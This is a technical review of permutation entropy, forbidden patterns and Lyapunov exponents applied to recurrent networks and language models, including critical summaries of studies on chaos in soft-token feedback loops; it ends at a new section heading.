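The logistic map x' = 4x(1 − x), started at 0.3, gives 0.3, 0.84, 0.538, 0.994, 0.022, 0.088 and 0.321. With m = 3 and τ = 1, the first window is (0.3, 0.84, 0.538). Its pattern is 1-3-2, because the first value is the smallest and the second is the largest. The seven numbers contain five windows, each with a different pattern. *ordpy* (Pessa and Ribeiro, 2021), which presents a software package for such methods, gives the exact long-run share of each pattern for this map and for a random walk, in which each value is the previous value plus an independent random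 step.

| Pattern | Window in the series above | Share in the logistic map | Share in a random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-2-3 | 0.022, 0.088, 0.321 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 2-3-1 | 0.538, 0.994, 0.022 | 4/15 | 1/8 |
| 3-1-2 | 0.994, 0.022, 0.088 | 1/5 | 1/8 |
| 2-1-3 | 0.84, 0.538, 0.994 | 2/15 | 1/8 |
| 1-3-2 | 0.3, 0.84, 0.538 | 1/15 | 1/8 |
| 3-2-1 | none | 0 | 1/4 |

For the logistic map, the entropy is

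H = (1/3) ln 3 + (4/15) ln(15/4) + (1/5) ln 5 + (2/15) ln(15/2) + (1/15) ln 15 ≈ 1.49

The maximum is ln 6 ≈ 1.79, so the normalized value is 0.83. The random walk has an entropy of 1.73, or 0.97 when normalized.

Permutation entropy alone does not distinguish chaos from randomness. In simulations by Pessa and Ribeiro, one chaotic map had nearly the same permutation entropy as a random process with long memory. Researchers therefore often also compute statistical complexity, which is the normalized entropy multiplied by a measure of how unequal the pattern frequencies are. It is zero for both a perfectly ordered series and a completely random one. The chaotic map and the random process had different complexities.

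Bandt and Pompe also compared permutation entropy with the Lyapunov exponent for 5,001 versions of the logistic map, and the two rose and fell together throughout the chaotic range. A theorem partly explains this. For interval maps with finitely many rising and falling pieces, H divided by m − 1 converges, as m grows, to the rate at which the system produces new information. For the logistic map above, this rate is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 per step, which corresponds to small gaps doubling. Order 3 gives 0.74, and convergence is slow. The theorem does not cover token generation, so a high permutation entropy in a language model is not an estimate of its Lyapunov exponent.

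### Forbidden patterns

The logistic map never produces the pattern 3-2-1, which is two falls in a row. A value is followed by a smaller one only if it is above 3/4, and the map sends every such value to one below 3/4. The next step must then be a rise. A pattern that a system's rule excludes is called a forbidden pattern. *On basic forbidden patterns of functions* (2009) gives 3-2-1 as the only forbidden pattern of order 3 for this map. Every longer pattern that contains two successive falls is forbidden too.

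Forbidden patterns can reveal that a random-looking series follows a deterministic rule, but they may appear only at higher orders. Another deterministic map doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. *Forbidden ordinal patterns in higher dimensional dynamics* (2007) shows that this map produces all six patterns of order 3 but only 18 of the 24 patterns of order 4.

A pattern may also be absent just because the record is short. *Noisy-chaotic time series and the forbidden/missing patterns paradigm* (2011) calls such a pattern "missing" rather than forbidden. A record of 256 tokens has only 251 windows of order 6, so at least 469 of the 720 possible patterns must be absent, whatever produced the text. One check is to lengthen the record, as Pessa and Ribeiro did, up to 6,000 values. The number of absent patterns approached zero for random walks but leveled off well above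 zero for the logistic map.

Noise makes forbidden ordinal patterns appear, which Tan and colleagues explain geometrically. Each pattern corresponds to a wedge-shaped region in the space of delay vectors. A noiseless trajectory may never enter some of these regions, but noise can push the measured points into them. Sampling from a language model could have the same effect. Under greedy decoding, a large number of missing patterns may just mean that the output is looping, because a series that repeats exactly every 20 tokens has at most 20 patterns, whether or not the system was ever chaotic.

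### Ties and amplitude

Permutation entropy needs a rule for ranking equal values. Bandt and Pompe assume that ties are rare and suggest breaking them by adding tiny random numbers. Pessa and Ribeiro's software instead ranks the earlier value as the smaller one, which is now the more common choice. In a language model, ties may not be rare. The 16-bit format BF16 has only 128 different values between 1 and 2, so a slowly changing component can take the same value several times in one window. The two rules can then give very different results. For example, if a component stays constant, ranking by time gives a single pattern and an entropy of 0, while random tie-breaking gives a normalized entropy near 1.

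Permutation entropy uses only the order of the values, so applying the same strictly increasing or decreasing function to every value leaves it unchanged. For example, the probability of the chosen token and its logarithm have the same permutation entropy. This is useful when the scale of a measurement is arbitrary, but a scale that changes from step to step can alter the order. If a component rises from 2 to 3 while the length of the whole vector rises from 10 to 20, the component divided by the length falls from 0.2 to 0.15. Transformers apply this kind of rescaling between layers, so the result can depend on whether a researcher records the vector before or after it.

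Because permutation entropy ignores amplitude, it also gives a large jump at a change of topic no more weight than a tiny fluctuation. Bandt and Pompe describe an extreme case in which adding independent noise to a constant series, however weak the noise, raises the entropy from zero to the maximum. If a model keeps repeating one word and its hidden state almost stops changing, rounding errors could determine the patterns and make the repetitive text look highly complex. Some later versions of the method reduce this problem by giving more weight to windows with larger changes.

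### Which number should a researcher analyze?

Like Takens' theorem, permutation entropy applies to one number per step, so the researcher must choose a channel. The channel could be a single component of the vector, a projection (a weighted sum of the components), the vector's length, or a quantity computed from the output probabilities.

A single component is the simplest choice, but a transformer's design gives it no special meaning. *Transformer Dynamics* notes this about the vectors that pass between layers: their components do not correspond to individual artificial neurons, so *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) uses the word "units" instead. The layers read the vector through weight matrices, and these can absorb a rotation. Suppose a rotation R turns every hidden state h into Rh, and each matrix W that reads the vector becomes WR⁻¹. The product is still

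WR⁻¹Rh = Wh

so the layer receives the same input as before. The matrices that write to the vector need a matching change. Many current models rescale the vector by its length between layers. A rotation does not affect the length, and the next matrix can absorb any learned scale factors. The rotated model therefore writes the same text, apart from rounding, but each component now has a different time series.

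Rotating the hidden states can change the permutation entropy of a single component, even though it preserves all distances between the states. Suppose a hidden state has two components, and over six steps the first is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and the second is 2, −2, 2, −2, 2, −2. The first component always rises, so its permutation entropy is 0. After a 45-degree rotation, one of the new components is proportional to the sum of the old ones, 3, 0, 5, 2, 7, 4. At order 3, this series alternates between the patterns 2-1-3 and 1-3-2, so its entropy is ln 2, or 0.39 when normalized.

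Training can still make some axes unusual, for instance by giving a few components very large values. Some axes in a network also can't be rotated freely. In many recurrent networks, a nonlinear function acts on each component of the state separately, so each component is a distinct neuron. The same is true of the neurons inside a transformer's layers.

Other channels avoid the rotation problem. The length of the hidden state stays the same under rotation, but it doesn't reflect changes of direction. A projection onto a direction defined by the model's output also works. For example, the difference between the scores of "yes" and "no" is a weighted sum of the components that the network uses to compute the scores.

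*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) defines next-token entropy as the Shannon entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, the entropy is 0.58 nats. *HALT* (2026), a method for detecting false statements in generated text, uses a similar series, the logarithms of the 20 highest probabilities at each step. Neither series requires access to the hidden states.

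Next-token entropy measures the model's uncertainty at one step, while permutation entropy measures how varied the ups and downs of a series are. A model that is nearly certain of every token can still produce a next-token entropy series with high permutation entropy, because permutation entropy depends on the order of the values, not on how much they differ.

One can also combine channels by treating the list of their patterns in each window as a single joint pattern. The number of possible joint patterns grows exponentially with the number of channels. With 100 channels and order 4, there are 24¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁸. If no joint pattern occurs twice, the entropy is the logarithm of the number of windows and gives no information about the dynamics. With thousands of channels, this would probably happen for almost any text.

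### Permutation entropy in recurrent and spiking networks

Carroll (2019), in *Mutual Information and the Edge of Chaos in Reservoir Computers*, used joint patterns of order 4 to study reservoir computers. These are recurrent networks whose internal connections stay fixed, while training adjusts only the weights used to sum the nodes' signals. Each network had 100 nodes and received one variable of the Lorenz system as input. Carroll tried four types of node, with 6,000 random parameter settings for each, and compared the entropy with the network's largest Lyapunov exponent.

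For the most common type of node, permutation entropy clearly increased as the Lyapunov exponent approached zero from below. Two other types showed the same trend, but their entropies varied widely when the exponent was near zero. The fourth type showed no relationship. Permutation entropy therefore cannot replace the Lyapunov exponent, even in these small networks, where a researcher can compute both.

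Carroll found no simple relation between the entropy of the trained output, which is a projection of the network's state, and the entropy of the whole network. Low or high entropy in one projection of a language model's hidden state may likewise be weak evidence about the rest of the vector. *Dynamics and Computational Principles of Echo State Networks* (2025) tracks the permutation entropy of a still narrower channel, the activity of a single neuron, in a sliding window.

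Permutation entropy can stay high when behaviour is perfectly regular, as a study of a spiking network shows. Vidybida and Shchur (*From chaos to clock in reverberating neural net. Case study*, 2022) simulated 25 neurons that send each other brief pulses with fixed delays. After a 4-millisecond stimulus, the network ran without input or noise. Its activity looked chaotic for about 26 minutes, then settled into a cycle that repeated every 10.4 milliseconds.

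Vidybida and Shchur summed the voltages of all 25 neurons every 0.1 milliseconds and divided the record into ten consecutive stretches, with the tenth starting when the cycle began. They applied a standard test for chaos, which gives values near 1 for chaotic series and near 0 for regular ones. The result stayed above 0.99 in the first nine stretches and dropped to 0.026 in the tenth. Spectral entropy, which measures how evenly a signal's power is spread across frequencies, also dropped sharply. Permutation entropy fell too, but it was "still considerably high" in the periodic stretch except at order 3.

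The cycle lasts 104 time steps, so it can contain up to 104 different patterns. There are 120 possible patterns at order 5, so even a periodic series with this cycle length could have a normalized entropy of up to 0.97. Similarly, if a language model keeps repeating a 40-token passage, the loop can contain all 24 patterns of order 4, and a researcher who looked only at the permutation entropy could miss the repetition. Raising the order helps, because the number of possible patterns grows while the loop can still contain at most 40, but higher orders need longer records.

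### Has anyone applied it to language models?

No published study appears to compute the permutation entropy of a language model's hidden states during generation. *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (Sepúveda Fontaine and Amigó, 2025) lists uses in epilepsy, sleep apnea, speech and wind power, among others, but none on the activations of artificial networks.

The closest application, *Spot the Bot* (Gromov and Dang, 2023), analyzes the text itself. It compares literary works with texts from a GPT model and an older recurrent network, in English, Russian and Vietnamese. It represents words as vectors using methods independent of the model that wrote the text, computes the permutation entropy and statistical complexity of the resulting series, and trains a simple classifier on these two numbers.

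On new texts, the best classifiers distinguished literature from GPT output with 100 percent accuracy in English, 99.5 percent in Vietnamese and 89 percent in Russian. These results depended heavily on two settings, the number of components per word and the length of the word sequences. Gromov and Dang trained a separate classifier for each combination of settings and reported the best. A single classifier trained on all the combinations, with the settings as extra inputs, was only 57 percent accurate, so no single range of entropy values marks machine-written text. The study compared published literature with generated passages, so the classifiers may have detected differences in style rather than in how people and models produce text.

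### Detrended fluctuation analysis and phase synchronization in GPT-2

Ugail and Howard (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, recorded hidden states during generation but used two statistics other than permutation entropy. They argue that their combined measure gives a richer description than permutation entropy, but they did not compute permutation entropy for comparison.

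Their model was GPT-2-medium, which has 24 layers and hidden states with 1,024 components. It generated 256 tokens in each of 15 trials under five conditions:

- **Complex:** prompts asked for proofs, plans or explanations, with sampling at temperature 1.
- **Repetition:** prompts asked the model to repeat a word or phrase, at temperature 0.7.
- **Noisy:** the complex prompts again, at temperature 2.5.
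- **Pruned:** the complex prompts, after removal of 12 of the 16 attention heads (parallel units of the attention step) in each of the top four layers.
- **Noisy weights:** the complex prompts, after the addition of random noise to the weights of the same four layers.

Ugail and Howard recorded 32 randomly chosen components from each of layers 1, 4, 7 and 10, which gave 128 channels.

The first statistic, the Hurst exponent, comes from detrended fluctuation analysis, which measures how long fluctuations in a series persist. For each channel, Ugail and Howard subtracted the mean and computed a running total. They cut this total into windows of s tokens, fitted a straight line in each window and measured the typical distance F(s) between the total and the line, for s = 4, 8, 16 and 32. The Hurst exponent is the slope of log F(s) against log s. For independent random values it is about 0.5,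 so F doubles when the window is four times as long. With an exponent of 0.72, F grows by a factor of about 2.7, because high values tend to follow high values. Since the longest window was 32 tokens, the result describes persistence over a few dozen tokens, not over a whole text.

They then converted the average exponent into a score that is highest when the exponent is 0.7, which they chose because it is typical of brain recordings of people who are awake. They acknowledge that nothing about transformers justifies this choice.

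The second statistic measures how the channels move in and out of step. Ugail and Howard filtered each channel to keep cycles of about 7 to 20 tokens and found each channel's phase, its position within the cycle, at every step. If θᵢ(t) is the phase of channel i at step t, then

R(t) = |average over i of exp(iθᵢ(t))|

where the i in the exponent's factor before θ is the imaginary unit. R is 1 when all channels are in phase and near 0 when their phases are spread evenly. The standard deviation of R over the 256 steps is the "metastability". The combined index, Ψ′, is the average of the two scores after each has been put on a common scale across all 75 trials.

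| Condition | Hurst exponent | Metastability | Ψ′ (mean ± standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex | 0.721 | 0.041 | 0.411 ± 0.077 |
| Repetition | 0.672 | 0.039 | −0.575 ± 0.098 |
| Noisy | 0.691 | 0.040 | −0.194 ± 0.063 |
| Pruned | 0.722 | 0.039 | 0.167 ± 0.088 |
| Noisy weights | 0.717 | 0.040 | 0.191 ± 0.078 |

Ugail and Howard compared the complex condition with each of the others. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference from the noisy condition was statistically significant. The difference from repetition was not (reported t = 2.48).

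That value does not fit their own table. In this test, t is the difference between two means divided by the standard error of the difference. For complex and repetition, the table gives

t = (0.411 + 0.575) / √(0.077² + 0.098²) ≈ 7.9

The overall test has the same problem. F is about 22.6 when calculated from the table, but the reported value is 3.75. The separately reported spread of the individual trials agrees with the table, so the error is probably in the tests. If so, repetition differs from complex text more clearly than noisy text does, and the differences for the two damaged models are still not significant after the correction. Ugail and Howard drew the 15 prompts for each condition with replacement from a set of 10, so the trials were not fully independent.

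The results held up fairly well when Ugail and Howard used random subsets of the 128 channels. Averaging over many components makes the index less dependent on any one axis, although they did not test rotated axes. The choice of layers mattered more. With only layers 1 and 4, the pruned model scored 0.444 and the intact one 0.196, even though they describe the complex condition as highest in every subset of layers.

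The pruning changed only layers 20 to 23, which could affect these lower layers only through the tokens the model had already chosen. Ugail and Howard therefore suggest that the pruned model's different text may explain its higher score. The same reasoning applies to the whole experiment, because the weights up to layer 10 were identical in all five conditions. The index therefore compares how the same ten layers process five kinds of text. Without controls matched for features such as repetitiveness and vocabulary, it cannot show that reasoning itself has distinctive dynamics.

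## Where can Lyapunov exponents of a network be computed reliably?

A Lyapunov exponent measures how quickly two trajectories that start from nearly the same state move apart or together, whereas permutation entropy and the Hurst exponent summarize a single recorded series. A researcher can find two moments in a recording when the state was nearly the same and compare what followed, or can perturb the system slightly and run it again. Perturbing the system is far more reliable, but it requires access to the network and a smooth update rule.

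### The exponent and the spectrum

For a rule with one variable, each step multiplies a small gap between two trajectories by the slope of the rule at the current value. The Lyapunov exponent λ is the long-run average of the logarithm of the slope's absolute value.

The logistic map 4x(1 − x) has slope 4 − 8x. Starting from 0.3, the slopes at the first six values have sizes 1.60, 2.72, 0.30, 3.95, 3.82 and 3.30, and their logarithms average 0.70. The exact long-run value is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The close match after six steps is luck, since the average after three steps is only 0.09. This exponent gives the time that the trajectories from 0.3 and 0.300001 need to separate fully:

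ln(1,000,000) / ln 2 ≈ 20 steps

With 3.2 in place of 4, the map settles into a cycle of two values and the exponent is −0.92, so small gaps shrink on average to about 40 percent of their size per step. Chaos requires values that stay bounded as well as a positive exponent. Doubling a number at every step also has an exponent of ln 2, but it isn't chaotic because the numbers grow without limit.

With several variables, the Jacobian replaces the slope, and the growth of a gap depends on its direction. Clark (2026), in *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks*, describes a tiny ball of starting states that the rule stretches into an ellipsoid. If σᵢ(n) is the factor by which the i-th longest axis has grown after n steps, the i-th exponent is

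λᵢ = limit of (1/n) ln σᵢ(n) as n increases

The factors σᵢ(n) are the singular values of the product of the n Jacobians along the trajectory. The system has one exponent per variable, and the full list is called the Lyapunov spectrum. A randomly chosen gap almost always has some component along the fastest-growing axis, so the largest exponent eventually dominates its growth. Under mild conditions, a theorem by Valery Oseledets guarantees that the limits defining the exponents exist and are the same for all typical trajectories on the attractor.

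The Hénon map has exponents of about 0.42 and −1.62. They add up to ln 0.3 because each step multiplies every area by 0.3. On the map's attractor, lengths grow while areas shrink, so its dimension should lie between 1 and 2. The Kaplan–Yorke formula gives 1 + 0.42/1.62 ≈ 1.26. Under suitable conditions, the sum of the positive exponents equals the rate at which the system produces new information.

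A smooth, invertible change of coordinates leaves all the Lyapunov exponents unchanged. For example, rotating a network's hidden states doesn't affect the exponents, though it can completely change the permutation entropy of one component.

### Estimates from a recorded series

Wolf's algorithm, as Tan and colleagues describe it, builds delay vectors, picks one and finds its nearest neighbour. The neighbour must come from another part of the record, because vectors only a few steps apart may be close just because little time has passed. If the distance starts at L and is L′ a few steps later, the pair contributes ln(L′/L). Before the distance becomes as large as the attractor, the algorithm finds a new neighbour and repeats the procedure. The exponent is the sum of the contributions divided by the total number of steps. If three pairs grow by factors of 4, 3 and 3 over two steps each, the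 estimate is (ln 4 + ln 3 + ln 3)/6 ≈ 0.60. The growth of a triangle's area gives the sum of the first two exponents in the same way.

Wolf's algorithm follows one trajectory and one neighbour at a time, so a few unusual pairs can distort the result. Michael Rosenstein and colleagues instead paired every vector with its nearest neighbour and averaged the logarithms of the distances n steps later. (Tan and colleagues use Rosenstein's name for Wolf's algorithm when it stops at the largest exponent.) Holger Kantz's method uses all neighbours within a chosen radius:

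S(n) = average over starting points of ln(average distance to the neighbours after n steps)

If nearby trajectories separate exponentially, S(n) rises along a straight line whose slope is the largest exponent. The curve flattens once the distance between trajectories is as large as the attractor. Tan and colleagues advise plotting the curve for many radii and embedding dimensions to find the straight part.

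An embedding also creates exponents that the system does not have. The Hénon map has two exponents, but five-dimensional delay vectors from it would give five, three of them spurious. In theory, reversing the time series flips the sign of the true exponents but not the spurious ones. Tan and colleagues note that this works less well in practice, so most researchers compute only the largest exponent.

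All these methods need moments when the system returns close to an earlier state. A text of a few hundred tokens, recorded as vectors with thousands of components, may contain hardly any. A researcher who has the weights can create a nearby state at any distance from any given state, and so has little reason to look for one in a record.

Recorded series are still useful when a company gives access only to a model's outputs, or when a researcher wants to apply the same method to a network and a brain recording. Researchers may also turn to them when the update rule has jumps, as token selection does, because the Jacobian doesn't capture the jumps. But the algorithms that estimate exponents from recorded series return a number for any series, even if the system has no Lyapunov exponent.

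### Computation from the equations

The simplest direct method is to run two copies of the system that start a small distance ε apart. After each step, the researcher records the logarithm of the factor by which the distance changed, then moves the second copy back to distance ε from the first along the line between them. The average of these logarithms is the largest exponent. Resetting the distance after every step keeps it smaller than the attractor.

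The other method uses Jacobians to follow infinitely small gaps, so there is no ε to choose. Multiplying the Jacobians together fails on long runs because the entries become too large or too small for the computer to represent. The columns of the product also turn toward the fastest-growing direction, which hides the other exponents. The usual remedy is a QR decomposition. At each step, the researcher multiplies several perpendicular vectors of length 1 by the Jacobian, then subtracts from each new vector the parts that point along the earlier ones. The researcher records the logarithms of the remaining lengths and resets every length to 1. The averages of these logarithms are the exponents, from largest to smallest.

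This method needs only the products of a transformer's Jacobian with single vectors, which automatic differentiation provides without computing the full Jacobian. Computing the first four exponents takes four such products per step.

### Random and trained recurrent networks

In 1988 Haim Sompolinsky, Andrea Crisanti and Hans-Jürgen Sommers studied chaos in networks with random connections. In a simple version with N neurons, the rule is

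xᵢ' = Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ tanh(xⱼ)

The function tanh keeps each neuron's output between −1 and 1. The connection strengths Jᵢⱼ are random numbers with mean zero and variance g²/N, so g sets how strongly the neurons affect each other. If all neurons are silent, they stay silent. Near this state tanh has slope 1, so the Jacobian is the matrix J, and in a large network the largest exponent is ln g. With g = 0.9 this exponent is −0.11, and any activity dies out. With g = 1.1 it is 0.10, so small activity grows until tanh limits it. In the limit of infinitely many neurons, chaos begins exactly at g = 1.

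*Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (Engelken, Wolf and Abbott, 2020) computed the whole spectrum with QR decompositions. According to Clark, the paper found that the attractor's dimension grows in proportion to the number of neurons, but in continuous time stays below about a tenth of that number. A chaotic network of 1,000 neurons could therefore have an attractor with nearly 100 dimensions. Delay embedding might then need about 200 values per vector and an extremely long time series to fill that space, whereas the QR method needs no embedding. Clark has since derived the spectrum for large networks mathematically, a problem Sompolinsky and colleagues had left open. The AI model GPT-6 Astra produced the initial derivation.

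An input changes a network's exponents even if it does not depend on the network's state, because it changes which states the network visits. The slope of tanh is 1 at zero but only 0.07 at 2, so an input that pushes many neurons toward their limits tends to shrink the gap between two copies of the network started in slightly different states. When a recurrent network processes an existing text, both copies in this twin computation receive the same tokens, so the exponent measures how quickly the effect of the starting state fades. When the network generates its own text, a gap between the copies can also change the tokens they receive next. The exponent for a fixed text does not include this effect.

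Exponents near zero are useful for training. With an exponent of −0.1, the effect of a small change shrinks to about 0.005 percent of its original size after 100 steps, so the network can hardly learn from distant tokens. With an exponent of 0.1, the effect grows about 22,000-fold over the same number of steps. Clark cites work in which pushing the exponents toward zero during training improved the learning of long-range dependencies.

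Some networks of spiking neurons behave irregularly without a positive Lyapunov exponent. Infinitely small disturbances die out, but a finite one, such as removing a single spike, sends the network onto a different path. Clark calls this "stable chaos". Token selection could have a similar effect, since a tiny change in the scores usually leaves the text unchanged but a larger one can replace a token.

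### Self-attention applied in a loop

A transformer's attention layer can work as a recurrent network if the model applies it repeatedly to its own output. Tomihari and Karakida (2025), in *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, studied such loops, mainly on Sudoku puzzles. One of their designs has the rule

X' = normalize(X + η(C + attention(X)))

where X is the current set of vectors, C the encoded puzzle and η a step size. Each step is another pass over the same puzzle, so time does not mean generation steps here.

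Only models with the normalization step reached high accuracy, and their exponents clustered around zero. The largest exponent of these successful models was slightly positive, about 0.1. Models whose design forces an energy to fall at each step had negative exponents and lower accuracy. A loop trained on a small language dataset had a largest exponent of 0.196. Tomihari and Karakida conclude that good models operate close to the boundary between convergence and chaos.

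However, they trained the models without normalization, and they trained the energy-based models for only one epoch because longer training was unstable. The lower accuracy of the energy-based models may therefore reflect too little training. Each exponent also came from just 16 passes on one randomly chosen example. With an exponent of 0.1 per pass, the gap between two nearby trajectories grows about fivefold in 16 passes, and that growth could be temporary. A run of 10,000 passes gives better evidence of chaos, because two nearby trajectories of one model separated exponentially. The loops also lacked the attention mask, position information and feed-forward layers that language models normally have.

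### A smooth loop built from a language model

Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, computed exponents for complete pretrained language models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2 and Llama-3 families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, by turning them into soft-token loops. At each step of a loop, the model receives a fixed chat prompt followed by a single vector x. The average of the token embeddings, weighted by the model's next-token probabilities, then replaces x. The loop's state is x, which has 896 components in the smallest model, the one Jones studied in most detail.

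Jones writes the Jacobian of one step as a product of three factors:

Jacobian of the loop = (1/T) × covariance of the token embeddings × Jacobian of the network

The network's Jacobian describes how the final hidden state responds to a change in x. The covariance of the token embeddings, weighted by the next-token probabilities, determines how far the average embedding then moves. This covariance is large when tokens with very different embeddings share the probability, and close to zero when one token has almost all of it. If a model has separate input and output embeddings, the covariance between the two sets replaces it.

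With only two possible tokens, the first two factors equal p(1 − p)/T times a fixed matrix, where p is the probability of the first token. For scores of 2 and 1, p(1 − p)/T is 0.025 at T = 10, 0.20 at T = 1, 0.21 at T = 0.5 and 0.0005 at T = 0.1, so both high and low temperatures tend to shrink gaps. But when the two tokens nearly tie, p(1 − p)/T is about 0.25/T, which reaches 2.5 at T = 0.1, so a low temperature alone does not rule out chaos. In four long sweeps without other changes to the models, Jones found chaos only at temperatures between about 0.63 and 1.9.

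The transformer is also necessary for chaos in the smallest model. If x passed straight to the output, the loop would lower an energy function at every step, which would rule out cycles and chaos.

### How often the loop is chaotic

Jones varied the strength of steering as well as the temperature. Steering adds a fixed vector to the model's hidden states at one layer without changing its weights. The main steering vector was the average difference between hidden states for philosophical and neutral sentences, but steering in random directions also produced chaos.

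For each combination of temperature and steering strength, Jones usually discarded the first 300 steps and estimated the largest exponent over the next 300, using a twin trajectory at distance 10⁻⁶. Jones counted a loop as chaotic if this exponent was above 0.001 and the state did not repeat with any period up to 32. Because nearby settings can behave very differently, the share of chaotic settings depends on which region of settings is tested.

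| Model and region | Chaotic settings |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, main close-up | 30.1% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, larger area around the close-up | 54.4% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, broad range, various prompts | 5.9–14.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, one selected region | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, with steering | 6 of 1,024 confirmed |

For the broad range, Jones used the exponent alone. Jones chose the close-up regions after looking at earlier scans, so the higher percentages are not estimates of how common chaos is overall. Without steering, changing the temperature was enough to produce chaos in 11 of 14 dense models. (A dense model uses all its weights for every token.)

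A long irregular phase can also look like permanent chaos in a run of 600 steps. Jones continued 192 randomly chosen chaotic loops from each of the first two regions for 100,000 steps. Within that time, 74 percent of the loops from the close-up and 92 percent of those from the larger area did not become periodic. Jones also proved that three periodic orbits of the smallest model exist and attract nearby states, but there is no such proof for the chaotic loops.

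Jones used Jacobians to compute the first four exponents at three chaotic settings. The largest was between 0.11 and 0.42, and the next three were between −0.82 and −2.01. The Kaplan–Yorke dimension was therefore only 1.13 to 1.43, although the state has 896 components. In one chaotic loop, Jones also built delay vectors from a single quantity, the logarithm of the highest next-token probability. With three delays, only 3.4 percent of nearest neighbours were false. Delay embedding can thus work for a language model in the setup that comes closest to meeting the method's assumptions.

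Chaos in a soft-token loop may not be visible in its text, taken as the most probable token at each step. Along one line of settings, 65 of 182 chaotic loops repeated the same sequence of tokens for all 2,000 measured steps while the probabilities kept changing irregularly. The average embedding carries information that the text leaves out, whereas in ordinary generation the text determines the hidden states.

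### How many steps are enough?

Jones also tested how soon the sign of the largest exponent can be determined from the Jacobians. The largest stretch in a single step does not reliably indicate the sign. Its logarithm had a median of 2.98 per step in chaotic loops and 2.57 in periodic ones, although the median exponent of the chaotic loops was only 0.30. A direction stretched in one step may shrink in the next, and multiplying the Jacobians of several successive steps accounts for this.

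For 24 settings, Jones compared such products with exponents measured over the following 2,000 steps. Single steps gave the correct sign in 13 settings, blocks of 16 steps in 22, and averages over overlapping windows of 17 to 29 steps in 23. About 20 steps of a recorded trajectory were therefore enough to determine the sign in almost every setting, but not an accurate value.

In the chaotic loops, the typical overestimate was 0.32 per step for blocks of 8 and 0.036 for a single block of 32. Tomihari and Karakida used the same kind of estimate with one block of 16. Their systems differed, but a similar bias could account for part or all of a largest exponent of 0.1.

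### How rounding can create a positive exponent

A twin computation can give a positive exponent for a loop that is not chaotic. Suppose rounding adds a random error of relative size σ to each copy at every step. The difference between two independent errors is typically √2σ, so the gap cannot shrink below about that size. If the researcher keeps resetting the gap to a smaller ε, it appears to grow each time. Jones's formula for the measured exponent is

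measured exponent ≈ max{λ, ln(√2σ/ε)}

In 32-bit arithmetic, a single rounding causes a relative error of up to about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Errors also build up over the many operations in a pass through the model, so suppose that they reach 10⁻⁶. For a stable loop with a true exponent of −0.5, the formula gives these results:

| Offset ε | σ = 6 × 10⁻⁸ | σ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 10⁻⁶ | −0.50 | 0.35 |
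| 10⁻⁷ | −0.17 | 2.65 |

An offset of 10⁻⁶ is safe in 64-bit arithmetic, where a single rounding error is about 10⁻¹⁶, but in 32-bit arithmetic it could make this stable loop look chaotic. Jones used 10⁻⁴ in one set of 32-bit scans. In the 16-bit format BF16, a single rounding error can be 0.4 percent, so the offset would have to exceed about 0.5 percent of the state just to give a negative exponent, which is too large to count as infinitesimal.

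Repeating the measurement with a different offset ε reveals the error, because a true exponent stays about the same while a false one rises by 2.3 each time ε becomes ten times smaller. Jones calls the formula a rough model, since rounding can also make the two copies identical or move one of them toward another attractor. The formula did explain falsely positive exponents in early runs of a 70-billion-parameter model, where one normalization step used 32-bit arithmetic. Jones also compared twin exponents with exponents from automatic differentiation, which needs no offset. In 64-bit arithmetic, the results of the two methods differed by at most 0.0041 across 448 settings.

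### Do the exponents predict anything?

A useful exponent should predict what happens in a separate experiment. Jones ran the same loops twice in 64-bit arithmetic, changing only the batch layout (which other requests the processor handled at the same time), which slightly alters the rounding. Over 1,500 steps, the two runs drifted more than 1 percent apart in 190 of 192 chaotic loops and stayed closer than that in 182 of 192 periodic loops. In the last 500 steps, the text differed between runs in 173 of the chaotic loops and 7 of the periodic ones.

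The exponents also predicted when the runs would separate. With an initial gap of 10⁻¹⁶ and an exponent of 0.3, the gap should reach 1 percent after ln(10¹⁴)/0.3 ≈ 107 steps. The median ratio of observed to predicted times was 0.91. When Jones kept the matrix sizes fixed, the two runs were identical bit for bit, which supports rounding as the source of the difference. In BF16, almost all loops separated within one or two steps, so the test could no longer distinguish chaotic loops from periodic ones.

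Jones also coupled two copies of a loop by replacing each new vector with a mixture that contained a share c of the other copy's output. Mixing multiplies the difference between the copies by 1 − 2c, so a small difference should grow at the rate λ + ln|1 − 2c|, where λ is the loop's Lyapunov exponent. The measured rates were within 0.051 per step of this prediction. The formula was less accurate in predicting how much coupling would make the copies identical. For an exponent of 0.196, they should become identical above c = 0.089, but even in runs of 10,000 steps they needed a coupling between 0.12 and 0.15. The exponent describes average growth, and some parts of an attractor can stretch differences much more.

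### Why the soft-token loop is not ordinary generation

Jones's loop never selects a single token, and its context does not grow, so Jones does not claim that ordinary sampled generation is chaotic in this sense. The length of the window also affects the result. When Qwen2.5-7B took its last 8 or 16 average vectors as input instead of just one, the share of tested temperatures that produced chaos rose from about a third to more than four fifths.

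Soft Thinking, a published reasoning method, also feeds back average embeddings but lets the context grow. When Jones changed the batch size from 16 to 8, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answers to 21 percent of 256 school mathematics problems with Soft Thinking and 2.3 percent with ordinary greedy reasoning. This difference does not show that averaging was the cause, since 17.6 percent of answers changed even when the Soft Thinking procedure fed back only the most probable token. The model solved at most 30 percent of the problems with Soft Thinking, compared with 89 percent with greedy reasoning, and an unreliable procedure may be easier to disturb.

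Jones found no sign that chaos in the soft-token loop affects the accuracy of ordinary sampled answers. On 4,000 two-digit multiplication problems, Qwen2.5-7B was 7.1 percentage points less accurate when the loop for the same prompt was chaotic, but the gap disappeared after Jones controlled for difficulty.

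## Is ordinary token-by-token generation chaotic?

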